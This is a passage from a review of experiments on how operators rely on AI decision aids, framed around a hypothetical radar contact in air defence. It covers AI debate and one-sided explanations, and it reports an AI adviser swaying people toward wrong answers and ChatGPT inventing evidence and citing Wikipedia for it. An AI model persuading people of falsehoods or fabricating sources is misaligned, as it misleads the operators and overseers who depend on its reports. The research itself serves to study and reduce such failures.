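The study was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. In one set of blurred clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing with a rifle was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and wrong labels presumably don't make people more accurate. But if chance can produce a difference that large, the study could have missed a real benefit or harm of similar size.

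The most worrying result has little to do with AI. In the same model, trainees watching the clear clips have a 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when the stranger in military clothing has a rifle, but only a 32 per cent chance when he has an oddly shaped camera. They would therefore shoot the man with the camera about two times in three. A correct label did not significantly reduce this error.

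Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They base this on the clear clips, where 96.1 per cent of decisions were correct "when the correct decision was to withhold fire", against 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. That description contradicts their model. The percentages appear to be shares of the trainees' own choices, meaning that 96.1 per cent of their decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. If so, the trainees shot too readily, since nearly a third of their decisions to shoot were wrong.

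Most trainees were confident that they had made the right choice even when they hadn't, and confidence was higher with the blurred clips than with the clear ones. A short label that contradicts what an operator believes may therefore help little. A display that explained why the object was probably a camera might help more, but the experiment did not include one.

### What senior officers say they trust

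Attitude surveys measure trust more directly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe hypothetical options that differ in several features, then estimate how much each feature influences people's answers. Lushenko asked about AI for strategic decisions, such as those in an international crisis.

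Officers trusted AI more when it had a nonlethal purpose, was more precise, left a human some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success.

Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. It does show that officers hold considered views about AI, but an officer can give careful answers in a survey and still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a 12-hour watch. Some of the features that raised trust are also weak evidence of accuracy. For example, oversight by an international body might make a system more legitimate without making it better at identifying contact 41.

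### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments made different comparisons. In the West Point experiment, cadets weighed the advice against their own answers, and people often defend an answer they have already given. The French and Israeli experiments compared a machine with a human source. A pilot who prefers the controller to the drone might still rely on the drone rather than guess. Similarly, a preference for human sources might not make an operator any more sceptical of the software if its assessment and a status display are all the operator has.

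Whether people accept machine advice also depends on what they can check for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the stranger on video, and the cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide. Contact 41 is hidden by cloud and appears only as a symbol on a radar screen. The operator can read its speed and height but cannot see the aircraft, so the operator has less reason to resist the label. The Australian results probably apply best to weapons with a clear camera picture of the target.

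High stakes may make people more cautious about machines, as the Israeli result for collateral damage suggests, but research on choosing between human and automated advice is inconsistent. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people at an air base chose the automated aid more often as risk rose. A 2016 experiment by Pearson and colleagues on university students found no significant difference. In a weapons task, caution about the machine's advice protects civilians when the advice is to fire, but it could kill them when the machine correctly warns that the contact is an airliner.

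The frequency of errors probably matters more. In the aircraft tests and the Australian clips, the advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no military would accept in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, these experiments understate automation bias among experienced crews with good software.

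Live duty also adds pressures that a survey leaves out. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks for taking part, regardless of their answers. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than they would on an ordinary shift. Press reports that some operators in Gaza approved targets within 20 seconds are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machines. Commanders can also influence reliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such an order would approve bad recommendations without being personally biased, so training about automation bias would not solve the problem.

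## Do arguments on both sides help people catch a machine's mistakes?

People who see arguments for and against a machine's advice resist wrong advice better than people who see only arguments for it. But they also reject more correct advice, and in the experiments that compared them with people who read the underlying evidence, they did no better. The participants were mostly civilians judging factual claims, house prices and incomes. These experiments test the idea behind a pros-and-cons display more directly than the military experiments do, but in settings much less like the use of a weapon.

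### Debates between AI systems

AI-safety researchers use "debate" to mean a setup in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about a little-known technology was true. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. People chose correctly 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

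That is a clear gain, but from a low start, since a coin toss would score 50 per cent. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker. The percentages fit 53 correct judges out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after a single adviser. With groups that small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

An earlier experiment shows what the single adviser did to people's judgment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The AI systems could cite sources, and the judges could question them. Combining the published results by whether the adviser was right gives these figures:

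| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

The single adviser was very persuasive whichever side it took. It also distorted people's confidence, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time.

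But the researchers assigned the adviser's position at random, so it was wrong about half the time. If an adviser were right a share r of the time and people reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.84r + 0.37(1 - r)

which equals debate's 70 per cent when r is about 0.70. An adviser more reliable than that would leave people with fewer mistakes overall than a debate would. The calculation is rough, because debates might also go better on a task that the software finds easy. Still, a military would presumably want targeting software that is right far more than 70 per cent of the time, so debate's advantage in these experiments may not carry over.

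In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a simpler kind of AI help worked better than debate when raters checked whether sentences were factually correct. Showing them search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy to 73.3 per cent, significantly better than both the baseline and debate. Help that combined evidence with the AI's reasoning did not significantly improve on the baseline, nor did help that included the AI's verdicts and confidence.

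### Why a one-sided explanation persuades

Software can nearly always find reasons for its own answer. If it mistakes a light aeroplane for a drone because the aeroplane is silent and heading for the airfield, it can list both facts as reasons, but it would list the same facts for a real drone. A reader who finds the list reassuring will therefore accept the label whether it is right or wrong.

Recent experiments with language models mostly show this pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people agree more often with both correct and incorrect answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. Adding explanations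 raised reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. The source data that closed the gap between AI and human sources in the Israeli targeting experiments could have worked the same way.

One exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People agreed with 89.2 per cent of a language model's correct predictions when they saw its explanations, compared with 62.5 per cent when they saw the predictions alone. They also recovered from 47.5 per cent of its wrong predictions with explanations, compared with 27.5 per cent without them.

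The likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the explanation and notice where it goes wrong. An operator can check a claim about contact 41 this way only if the screen also gives access to the radar track or the flight plans. Even on the LSAT, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

### Both sides, one side or just the sources

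The most useful comparison for a pros-and-cons display is a small study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Each participant received 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to check. One group had no help. A second read ten paragraphs that a search tool had found on Wikipedia. A third read ChatGPT's verdict with a one-sided explanation, a fourth read ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim with no verdict, and a fifth read both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

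The last column gives sensitivity (d'), calculated from the published averages. Agreeing with ChatGPT counts as a hit when ChatGPT was right and as a false alarm when it was wrong.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
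| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

People who saw both sides did much better than people who saw ChatGPT's one-sided explanation when ChatGPT was wrong, and much worse when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant. The second argument made people less inclined to side with ChatGPT, whose verdict they had not seen. But d', which measures how well people told ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, barely differs between the two groups, which suggests that the second argument did not improve that ability.

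Showing arguments on both sides can still be worthwhile when wrong advice is common or very harmful. On these figures, the two displays lead to equal numbers of mistakes when the software is right 60 per cent of the time. If it were right on 950 of 1,000 contacts, arguments on both sides would prevent about 10 mistakes on the other 50 and add 133 on the 950. Nobody has tested ChatGPT's arguments at that level of accuracy, and arguments against a correct answer might be less convincing when the evidence is clearer.

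People were at least as accurate overall with the Wikipedia paragraphs as with the two-sided arguments. But they took about two and a half minutes per claim with the paragraphs, compared with one minute with the one-sided explanation. The experiment had only 16 people in each group, so it could have missed moderate differences between the better kinds of help.

### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the software narrows the possibilities to a few likely hypotheses and gives evidence for and against each. The person decides which ones to explore and makes the choice. For contact 41, the screen would show the evidence for and against both "attack drone" and "light aeroplane", without indicating which the software rated more likely.

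This goes further than the Navy's Basis for Assessment, which began with the software's own conclusion. Miller argues that people naturally form hypotheses and test them, and that a recommendation encourages them to skip that work. He accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as making decisions at scale.

*From Evidence to Decision* (Le et al., 2024) tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. The software gave the wrong price band for half of the 12 houses. One group saw the software's recommendation, another saw an explanation without the recommendation, and the third saw evidence for and against each price band. The d' figures are again calculated from the averages.

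| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evidence for and against each band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| d' | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

In this study, the two-sided evidence seems to have improved people's judgment of the software, not just made them warier of it. People who saw this evidence also had the best Brier scores and took no longer than the other groups. When people explained their choices in a follow-up, those shown evidence for every band sometimes noticed that two bands had similar support, which a recommendation would have hidden, and treated the case as uncertain.

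The next test had disappointing results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about a stranger, such as age and education, and asked them to estimate the probability that the stranger earned more than the median income. A simple statistical model gave them advice.

| Help | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
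|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation with the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, opened with buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

None of the differences in Brier score was statistically significant, so the poor result in the bottom row may be due to chance. Each person made only four estimates, which makes the averages noisy. People took significantly longer with the displays that included evidence than in the two quicker conditions, without any detectable benefit.

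Of the 91 people who had to click a button to see the evidence, only 57 opened it in every round. People with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the stranger's characteristics when they described how they had decided, an average of 1.6 in that group compared with 3.1 among those working alone. If an operator reads the software's list instead of the raw track, the list has to be good enough to make up for what the operator overlooks in the track.

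Le's team and Kornowicz used different tasks and different software, so the conflict between their results is hard to resolve. One difference that matters for weapons is how often the software was wrong. In the house-price test it was wrong half the time, which gave people many chances to benefit from doubting it. The income model would have been wrong about 5 of the 20 strangers.

### Why human-AI teams fell short

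Before most of these experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and the combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the results largely predate advice from modern language models.

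Martech Zone, a marketing site, reports that the average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, but it wrongly describes the teams as worse than either partner alone. The shortfall is relative to the better partner. In the earlier example, the software got 95 contacts in 100 right and the operator got 80, so a team that got 90 right would count as a loss even though it got 10 more right than the operator.

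Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, according to MIT Sloan, where the researchers work. That is discouraging for cases where the software is usually more accurate than its operator.

A study of radiologists points to one cause of the shortfall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, although the two overlap when an AI and a radiologist study the same X-ray.

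### Three reasons from one radar track

A list of reasons invites the same error. Suppose that contact 41 has a 5 per cent chance of being hostile before anyone considers the list, which means odds of 1 to 19. The list gives three reasons to think it hostile:

- It is heading for the airfield.
- Its distance from the airfield is falling steadily.
- Its projected path crosses the runway.

Suppose also that each reason, taken alone, is four times as likely to be true of a hostile contact as of a harmless one. If the three were independent, an operator could multiply the odds by 4 three times:

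(1/19) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19, or about 3.4 to 1

That is a 77 per cent chance that the contact is hostile. But all three reasons restate one radar track. An aircraft that is flying straight at the airfield will be getting closer to it, and its projected path will cross the runway. Once the operator knows the first fact, the other two add nothing:

(1/19) × 4 = 4/19, or about 0.21 to 1

The true chance is about 17 per cent. A commander who fires when an attack is more likely than not would fire in the first case and hold in the second, after reading the same list. If two of the reasons were independent and the third repeated one of them, the chance would be 46 per cent, so even one duplicate can change the decision. Duplicates in the contrary row could likewise make a hostile contact look safe.

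People seem to treat repetition as confirmation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. A language model gave an overall verdict on each car. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

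| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Separate verdicts agreed and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Separate verdicts disagreed and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the two verdicts agree made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, so they caught fewer errors. Across all the cars, d' for telling right advice from wrong stayed at about 0.3 with or without the separate verdicts. Mishra and colleagues point out that both verdicts came from the same model, so the same mistaken assumptions could affect how it assessed the photographs and the specifications. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with panels of AI advisers, similarly found that agreement among the advisers strongly influenced how much people relied on them.

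Trusting agreement is usually reasonable, because separate sources that agree are more likely to be right, but the researchers had deliberately removed that link. The result for disagreement is more worrying for a pros-and-cons display, because people who could see that the photographs and the specifications conflicted behaved as if they had not seen it. They were not told what the conflict meant, and people might ignore a contrary row such as "began near a civilian airstrip" for the same reason.

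### Weak, missing and false reasons

Most lists of pros and cons give each entry one line, however strong it is. Suppose three supporting reasons each multiply the odds of an attack by 1.5, and one contrary reason divides them by 10. An operator who counts lines would see three reasons in favor and one against, even though together the four reasons cut the odds to about a third of what they were.

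Le's team avoided that problem by displaying a weight for each piece of evidence. The weight is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, so people can add weights instead of multiplying factors. But adding them is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so three bars for one radar track would still mislead people.

Weights also can't represent a fact that the software doesn't have, and a paragraph can look complete even when the search behind it wasn't. In the experiment with Wikipedia, the search tool did not find all the information needed to check nearly a fifth of the claims. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 80.4 per cent of the time when the search was complete and 67.6 per cent when it wasn't. People's accuracy fell too, whichever kind of help they had.

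People may be able to fill such gaps themselves. Agarwal's radiologists did better when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, and an operator may likewise know that a flying club is holding a rally nearby. But *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that seeing an AI's reasoning can make people less likely to use such knowledge.

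A language model that has to argue both sides may invent evidence for the weaker one. One false claim in the experiment by Si and colleagues was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranks fifth. When asked to support the claim, ChatGPT repeated it and attributed it to Wikipedia. The opposing argument gave the correct rank, but both sounded confident, and a reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which was right. When people who saw arguments for both sides explained their decisions, they most often said that they had judged which side was more convincing.

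When ChatGPT could not make a case for the wrong side, it sometimes argued for the right one in both columns, and readers noticed. They also caught explanations whose facts contradicted their conclusions. Both clues depend on the model arguing badly. Carro and colleagues used a much newer model for their debates and required each debater to hold a consistent position, and people's judgments still improved. This is somewhat reassuring, although each debater had an opponent to attack its claims.

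An opposing argument helps less when both sides rely on the same mistake. Two copies of a model can produce opposing arguments about what a radar track means, but neither can correct the track if the radar put its start in the wrong place. Similarly, in the house-price test, the evidence for one house strongly favoured the middle price band, and every participant chose that band, but the house belonged in the top one. The same software had produced both the evidence and the error, so the list of evidence made the error more convincing.

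One way around this is to keep people away from the software's reasons until they have decided. *Beyond AI advice* describes a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. If people are right 80 per cent of the time, the software is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the procedure is right in

(0.80 × 0.95) + (0.80 × 0.05 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.944

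or 94.4 per cent of cases. That beats either person alone but falls just short of the software. Even fully independent reviewers add nothing to overall accuracy here, because they overrule the software too often when it is right.

### From used cars to contact 41

The reasoning errors are the findings most likely to carry over to weapons. Even highly trained radiologists treated overlapping evidence as independent, and an operator reading about a radar track has no obvious protection against doing the same. Air-defence personnel may be better at recognizing weak reasons than the laypeople who judged used cars, since they have much more experience and those in the Navy's studies already gave most weight to a few cues.

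The size of the benefit from two-sided arguments is far less certain to carry over, partly because operators can have less time. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment spent about 11 minutes on each task, while the operator facing contact 41 has about three. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort than a recommendation and recommends it for experts who have time to explore their options. A planner reviewing a target list fits that description better than an air-defence crew.

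Higher stakes might make operators more careful than people earning a few pounds online. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were somewhat more willing to withhold judgment and to override the AI when money was at stake. But AI advice sharply reduced their willingness to withhold judgment with or without money at stake. This matters because "I don't know" can be the best answer about contact 41 while there is still time to radio it.

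In the civilian tasks, there was also no enemy falsifying the houses or Wikipedia pages during the experiments to fool the people checking them. An attacker who learns which reasons count against firing can fake them. In the earlier figures, 95 per cent of attack drones but only 5 per cent of light aeroplanes fail to answer a transponder query, so an answer divides the odds that the aircraft is a drone by 19. If the enemy fits half of its drones with transponders that imitate a light aeroplane, an answer divides those odds by only about 1.8, while silence still multiplies them by 9.5.

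The trick mainly makes the contrary row less reliable. Operators who trust the old figures will let drones through, while those who have heard about the trick will start to doubt replies from real light aeroplanes.

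## Which design choices make operators rely on a display appropriately?

Showing arguments on both sides mostly made people warier of a machine's advice and did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Telling operators how reliable the software is, and its confidence about the current contact, has worked better, though few studies have tested this. Showing the software's reasoning can also help if operators can check it. There is much less evidence for graphical threat ratings, compulsory pauses and special training.

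### How sure is the software about this contact?

An operator who knows only that the software is right 75 per cent of the time can't tell which contacts to check again. Suppose it labels 100 contacts, 50 with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent. If the software is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, 45 of the higher-confidence labels and 30 of the lower-confidence ones would be right. The lower-confidence labels would then include 20 of the 25 mistakes, so an operator who sees the confidence figures would know which contacts to check first.

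The figures could also raise accuracy. If the operator working alone judges 80 per cent of contacts correctly, whatever the software's confidence, the best policy is to accept the software's confident labels and judge the doubtful contacts without its help. The software's labels would then give 45 correct decisions and the operator's judgments 40, for a total of 85, more than either would get alone. The gain disappears if the same contacts are hard for both, as when cloud hides contact 41 from the camera. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because software that reported 75 per cent for every contact would be perfectly calibrated but would give the operator no reason to check one contact before another.

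The best test of live confidence figures comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw continually updated figures for its confidence. The pilots who saw the live figures had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

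That last benefit may not carry over to weapons. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can notice the aircraft's condition getting worse and try something else, but an operator who has fired at contact 41 has little chance to reverse the decision.

Confidence figures don't always improve decisions. They brought no overall benefit in a simulated task of managing unmanned vehicles. People responded to low confidence by rejecting more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, took longer and reported a heavier workload.

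Another danger is a wrong label shown with high confidence. This could happen with a new type of drone, because developers measure calibration on past contacts. The operator in the example above would accept the label without checking it.

### Telling soldiers how often the aid fails

Canadian defence researchers studied a simpler aid for infantry, which Bryant (2009) describes in *Combat Identification (15au)*. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so the soldier has much the same problem as the operator with contact 41.

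How much weight to put on silence depends on how often the transponders fail. Suppose, leaving civilians aside, that half the people a soldier queries are enemies, who never reply, and half are friends. If 20 per cent of friendly transponders fail, a person who doesn't reply is five times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. If 40 per cent fail, an enemy is only two and a half times as likely. Suppose also that shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing an enemy. The soldier should then fire only if the person's appearance favours "enemy" by a factor of more than

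(chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × 5

where both chances take the silence into account. This comes to 1 with the better transponders and 2 with the worse ones. A soldier who doesn't know the failure rate can't adjust to it.

The Canadian team used the same logic to measure reliance. They calculated the best firing threshold from the share of enemies and the payoffs, then compared it with the threshold each participant used. The difference showed whether the person relied on the aid too much or too little.

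Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability on their own. When Wang, Jamieson and Hollands told them how reliable it was, their trust and reliance became appropriate. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was switched on and how it gave feedback affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. This is another reason to doubt trust ratings as a measure of a display.

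Professionals may find it hard to estimate reliability too. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 US Army drone operators a target-identification aid that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate. The operators had to verify each alert, so they could see the aid's mistakes. Overall, trust did not differ between the two groups, although it did differ among the most tired operators. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but it doesn't support the idea that operators will learn an aid's accuracy just by using it.

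### Where to put the reliability figure

In a third Canadian experiment, Neyedli and colleagues varied how the rifle aid's display showed its reliability. Participants told friends from enemies better when a graphic broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one element showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were shown separately. For contact 41, this might mean fading the "attack drone" symbol instead of printing a percentage elsewhere on the screen.

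This is probably because operators can't look at the label without seeing how reliable it is, but when busy they may skip a separate reliability figure.

An American experiment had less encouraging results. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, asked soldiers in virtual reality to judge from an approaching figure's camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, they saw only a box around the figure. In others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the software's estimate of how likely he was to be an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second, and this flickering was meant to convey uncertainty. As the figure approached, the estimate became steadier and more accurate.

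The 29 soldiers in the analysis showed little sign of making fewer mistakes with either display, and some sign of harm when the camouflage was clear but the figure started far away. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling the figure an enemy, and about 18 per cent of their "enemy" calls were wrong (uncertainty range 6 to 34 per cent). With the dots, about 33 per cent were wrong (20 to 47 per cent), and the bar gave a similar result. The ranges are wide and overlap, so the increase could be due to chance.

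Gardony and colleagues think that soldiers trusted the software more when they could not see the target well. But the software was least accurate when the figure was far away, and soldiers decided in 3.3 seconds on average, often too soon to benefit from its later, better estimates. A display of uncertainty may reassure operators more than it should when the target is distant or hidden, which is when they most want help.

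### Numbers, words or bars

Navy researchers Liebhaber and Feher wrote guidelines for a successor to the Basis for Assessment display and recommended against showing ratings as numbers. Their software rates each contact from 1 to 7, but the screen shows the rating as a graphic with the words High, Medium or Low.

The guidelines rest largely on what air-defence officers said they preferred. They said that threat is a fuzzy concept, that a number would suggest false precision and that three levels were enough. Older laboratory studies gave some support. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) found that graphics worked better for judging whether something was more or less threatening, and Wallsten and colleagues (1993) supported the view that words are easier to understand than numbers. But nobody had yet tested the new screen on operators, and Liebhaber and Feher say it would need a usability study.

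Reducing a seven-level rating to three words hides a lot of detail. If "Medium" covers ratings from 3 to 5, a contact's rating can rise from 3 to 5 with no change in its label, then become "High" with one more step. The proposed screen partly makes up for this by graphing the rating over time on all seven levels. That should spare operators the problem the Vincennes crew had with altitude.

Words also make it harder to apply a rule. A commander who wants 95 per cent certainty before firing can't tell whether "High" is enough. One operator might read "High" as "probably hostile" and another as "very dangerous if hostile".

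Whether to show a number should depend on what the number means. A threat rating of 5.3 on a seven-point scale isn't a probability, and nobody could check it against outcomes, so the officers were right to distrust it. But if a display gives a calibrated estimate that 19 in 20 similar contacts were drones, the operator can weigh that against the harm a mistake would cause. Replacing the estimate with "High" discards information that the developers worked to collect.

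The guidelines also improve on a plain list of pros and cons. The screen lists all the data the software used, with the most important first. A bar beside each item shows how much it raises or lowers the threat rating, with increases on the left and decreases on the right. The bars serve the same purpose as the weights in the house-price experiment.

They also invite the same double counting, because several of the Navy's cues (an aircraft's course, its distance from the ship and the closest point it will reach if nothing changes) come from one radar track. The order of the list matters as well. Liebhaber and Feher cite experiments in which the order of information changed the judgments of Navy and Army air-defence officers. They admit that putting familiar cues first won't stop people from relying on the first few, but they hope the bars will.

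### How much of the reasoning to show

US Army researchers have tested a different kind of detail, which they call agent transparency. The "agent" is software that proposes a plan, and transparency is how much of its reasoning the operator can see. The researchers' model has three levels. For contact 41, a level-one display would show what the software is doing now and that it proposes a missile. Level two would add the reason, for example that the guns can't reach far enough. Level three would add the predicted outcome, such as where the wreckage will fall, and could include how uncertain the prediction is.

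*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used this approach with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and measured the effects on performance, trust and workload. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, the Army's experiments on such tasks collectively suggest that people with more transparent software were better at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers the same kind of task and another in which infantry work with a ground robot, and also reports that team performance rose with transparency.

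The one-sided explanations in most civilian experiments did not improve both acceptance and rejection. The task may explain the difference. An operator can check a plan to send a certain vehicle by a certain route against the map, the fuel and the orders, just as people can check an answer to an LSAT question. A label on a silent radar contact is harder to check, so these results apply better to choosing between a missile and the guns than to deciding what contact 41 is.

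Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that operators could benefit from the extra detail in a more transparent display without a higher workload. Adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust further, but there is no reason it should, since an honest statement of uncertainty ought to lower trust in some plans.

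More transparency usually helps people use advice accurately, but it can also make them readier to agree with it. In one experiment with unmanned vehicles, people with more transparent software checked its advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. They decided faster, which would be a benefit if the advice were good. In another, adding information that made the situation more ambiguous encouraged complacency. A designer who adds a level of reasoning to the display therefore has to measure whether operators still look at the raw data.

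### Making the operator stop and think

All these displays depend on operators using the evidence they see against the advice, but a 1992 flight-simulator experiment suggests that they may not. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters shut it down, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

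Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A row of contrary evidence in the display might correct the weak form by putting the evidence in front of the operator. It would do little for an operator who reads the row and assumes that the software is more likely to be right.

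Making people decide before they see the advice can reduce such deference. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. They call these methods cognitive forcing. In their experiment with 199 people, participants relied less on wrong AI advice under cognitive forcing than when they were given simple explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a military that chose displays by operator preference would probably reject the most effective ones.

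People can also end up defending their first answer, as the West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested may have done. Designers would need to know whether operators who decide first still accept correct advice, particularly a warning that what they took for a drone is an airliner.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other sources of friction, which they call reflection machines and defeaters. A reflection machine prompts people to reconsider a decision. After the operator approves an attack on contact 41, the machine might display the question "What would this track look like if the contact were a light aeroplane?"

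In philosophy, a defeater is information that takes away the justification for a belief. "Began near a civilian airstrip" counts directly against the label "attack drone", so it clearly belongs among the cons. "The receiver missed replies from two friendly aircraft this morning" undermines the main reason for thinking contact 41 is hostile, without suggesting that it is harmless. Most lists of pros and cons have no obvious place for the receiver problem, although it would fit under the table's assumptions.

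The case for these tools is philosophical so far. A general prompt to be careful may achieve nothing, since telling operators to slow down and check is of little use if they have no new information to check. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), prompts meant to correct people's trust did not make them use automated advice more accurately, but greater transparency did.

Friction also takes time. A 20-second prompt for each of the 100 contacts in the calibration example adds about 33 minutes. Prompting only for the 50 doubtful labels halves the delay and still covers 20 of the 25 mistakes, but the operator gets no prompt for the other five, which the software labeled wrongly with high confidence.

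The weapon's mode matters even more than the number of prompts. A prompt only delays the shot if the weapon waits for the operator's approval (operator in the loop), but it uses up the time for a veto if the weapon will fire unless the operator stops it (operator on the loop). A forced pause is safe for a light aeroplane mistaken for a drone only if it also delays the launch, and that delay gives a real drone more time to arrive.

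### Would practice with wrong advice help?

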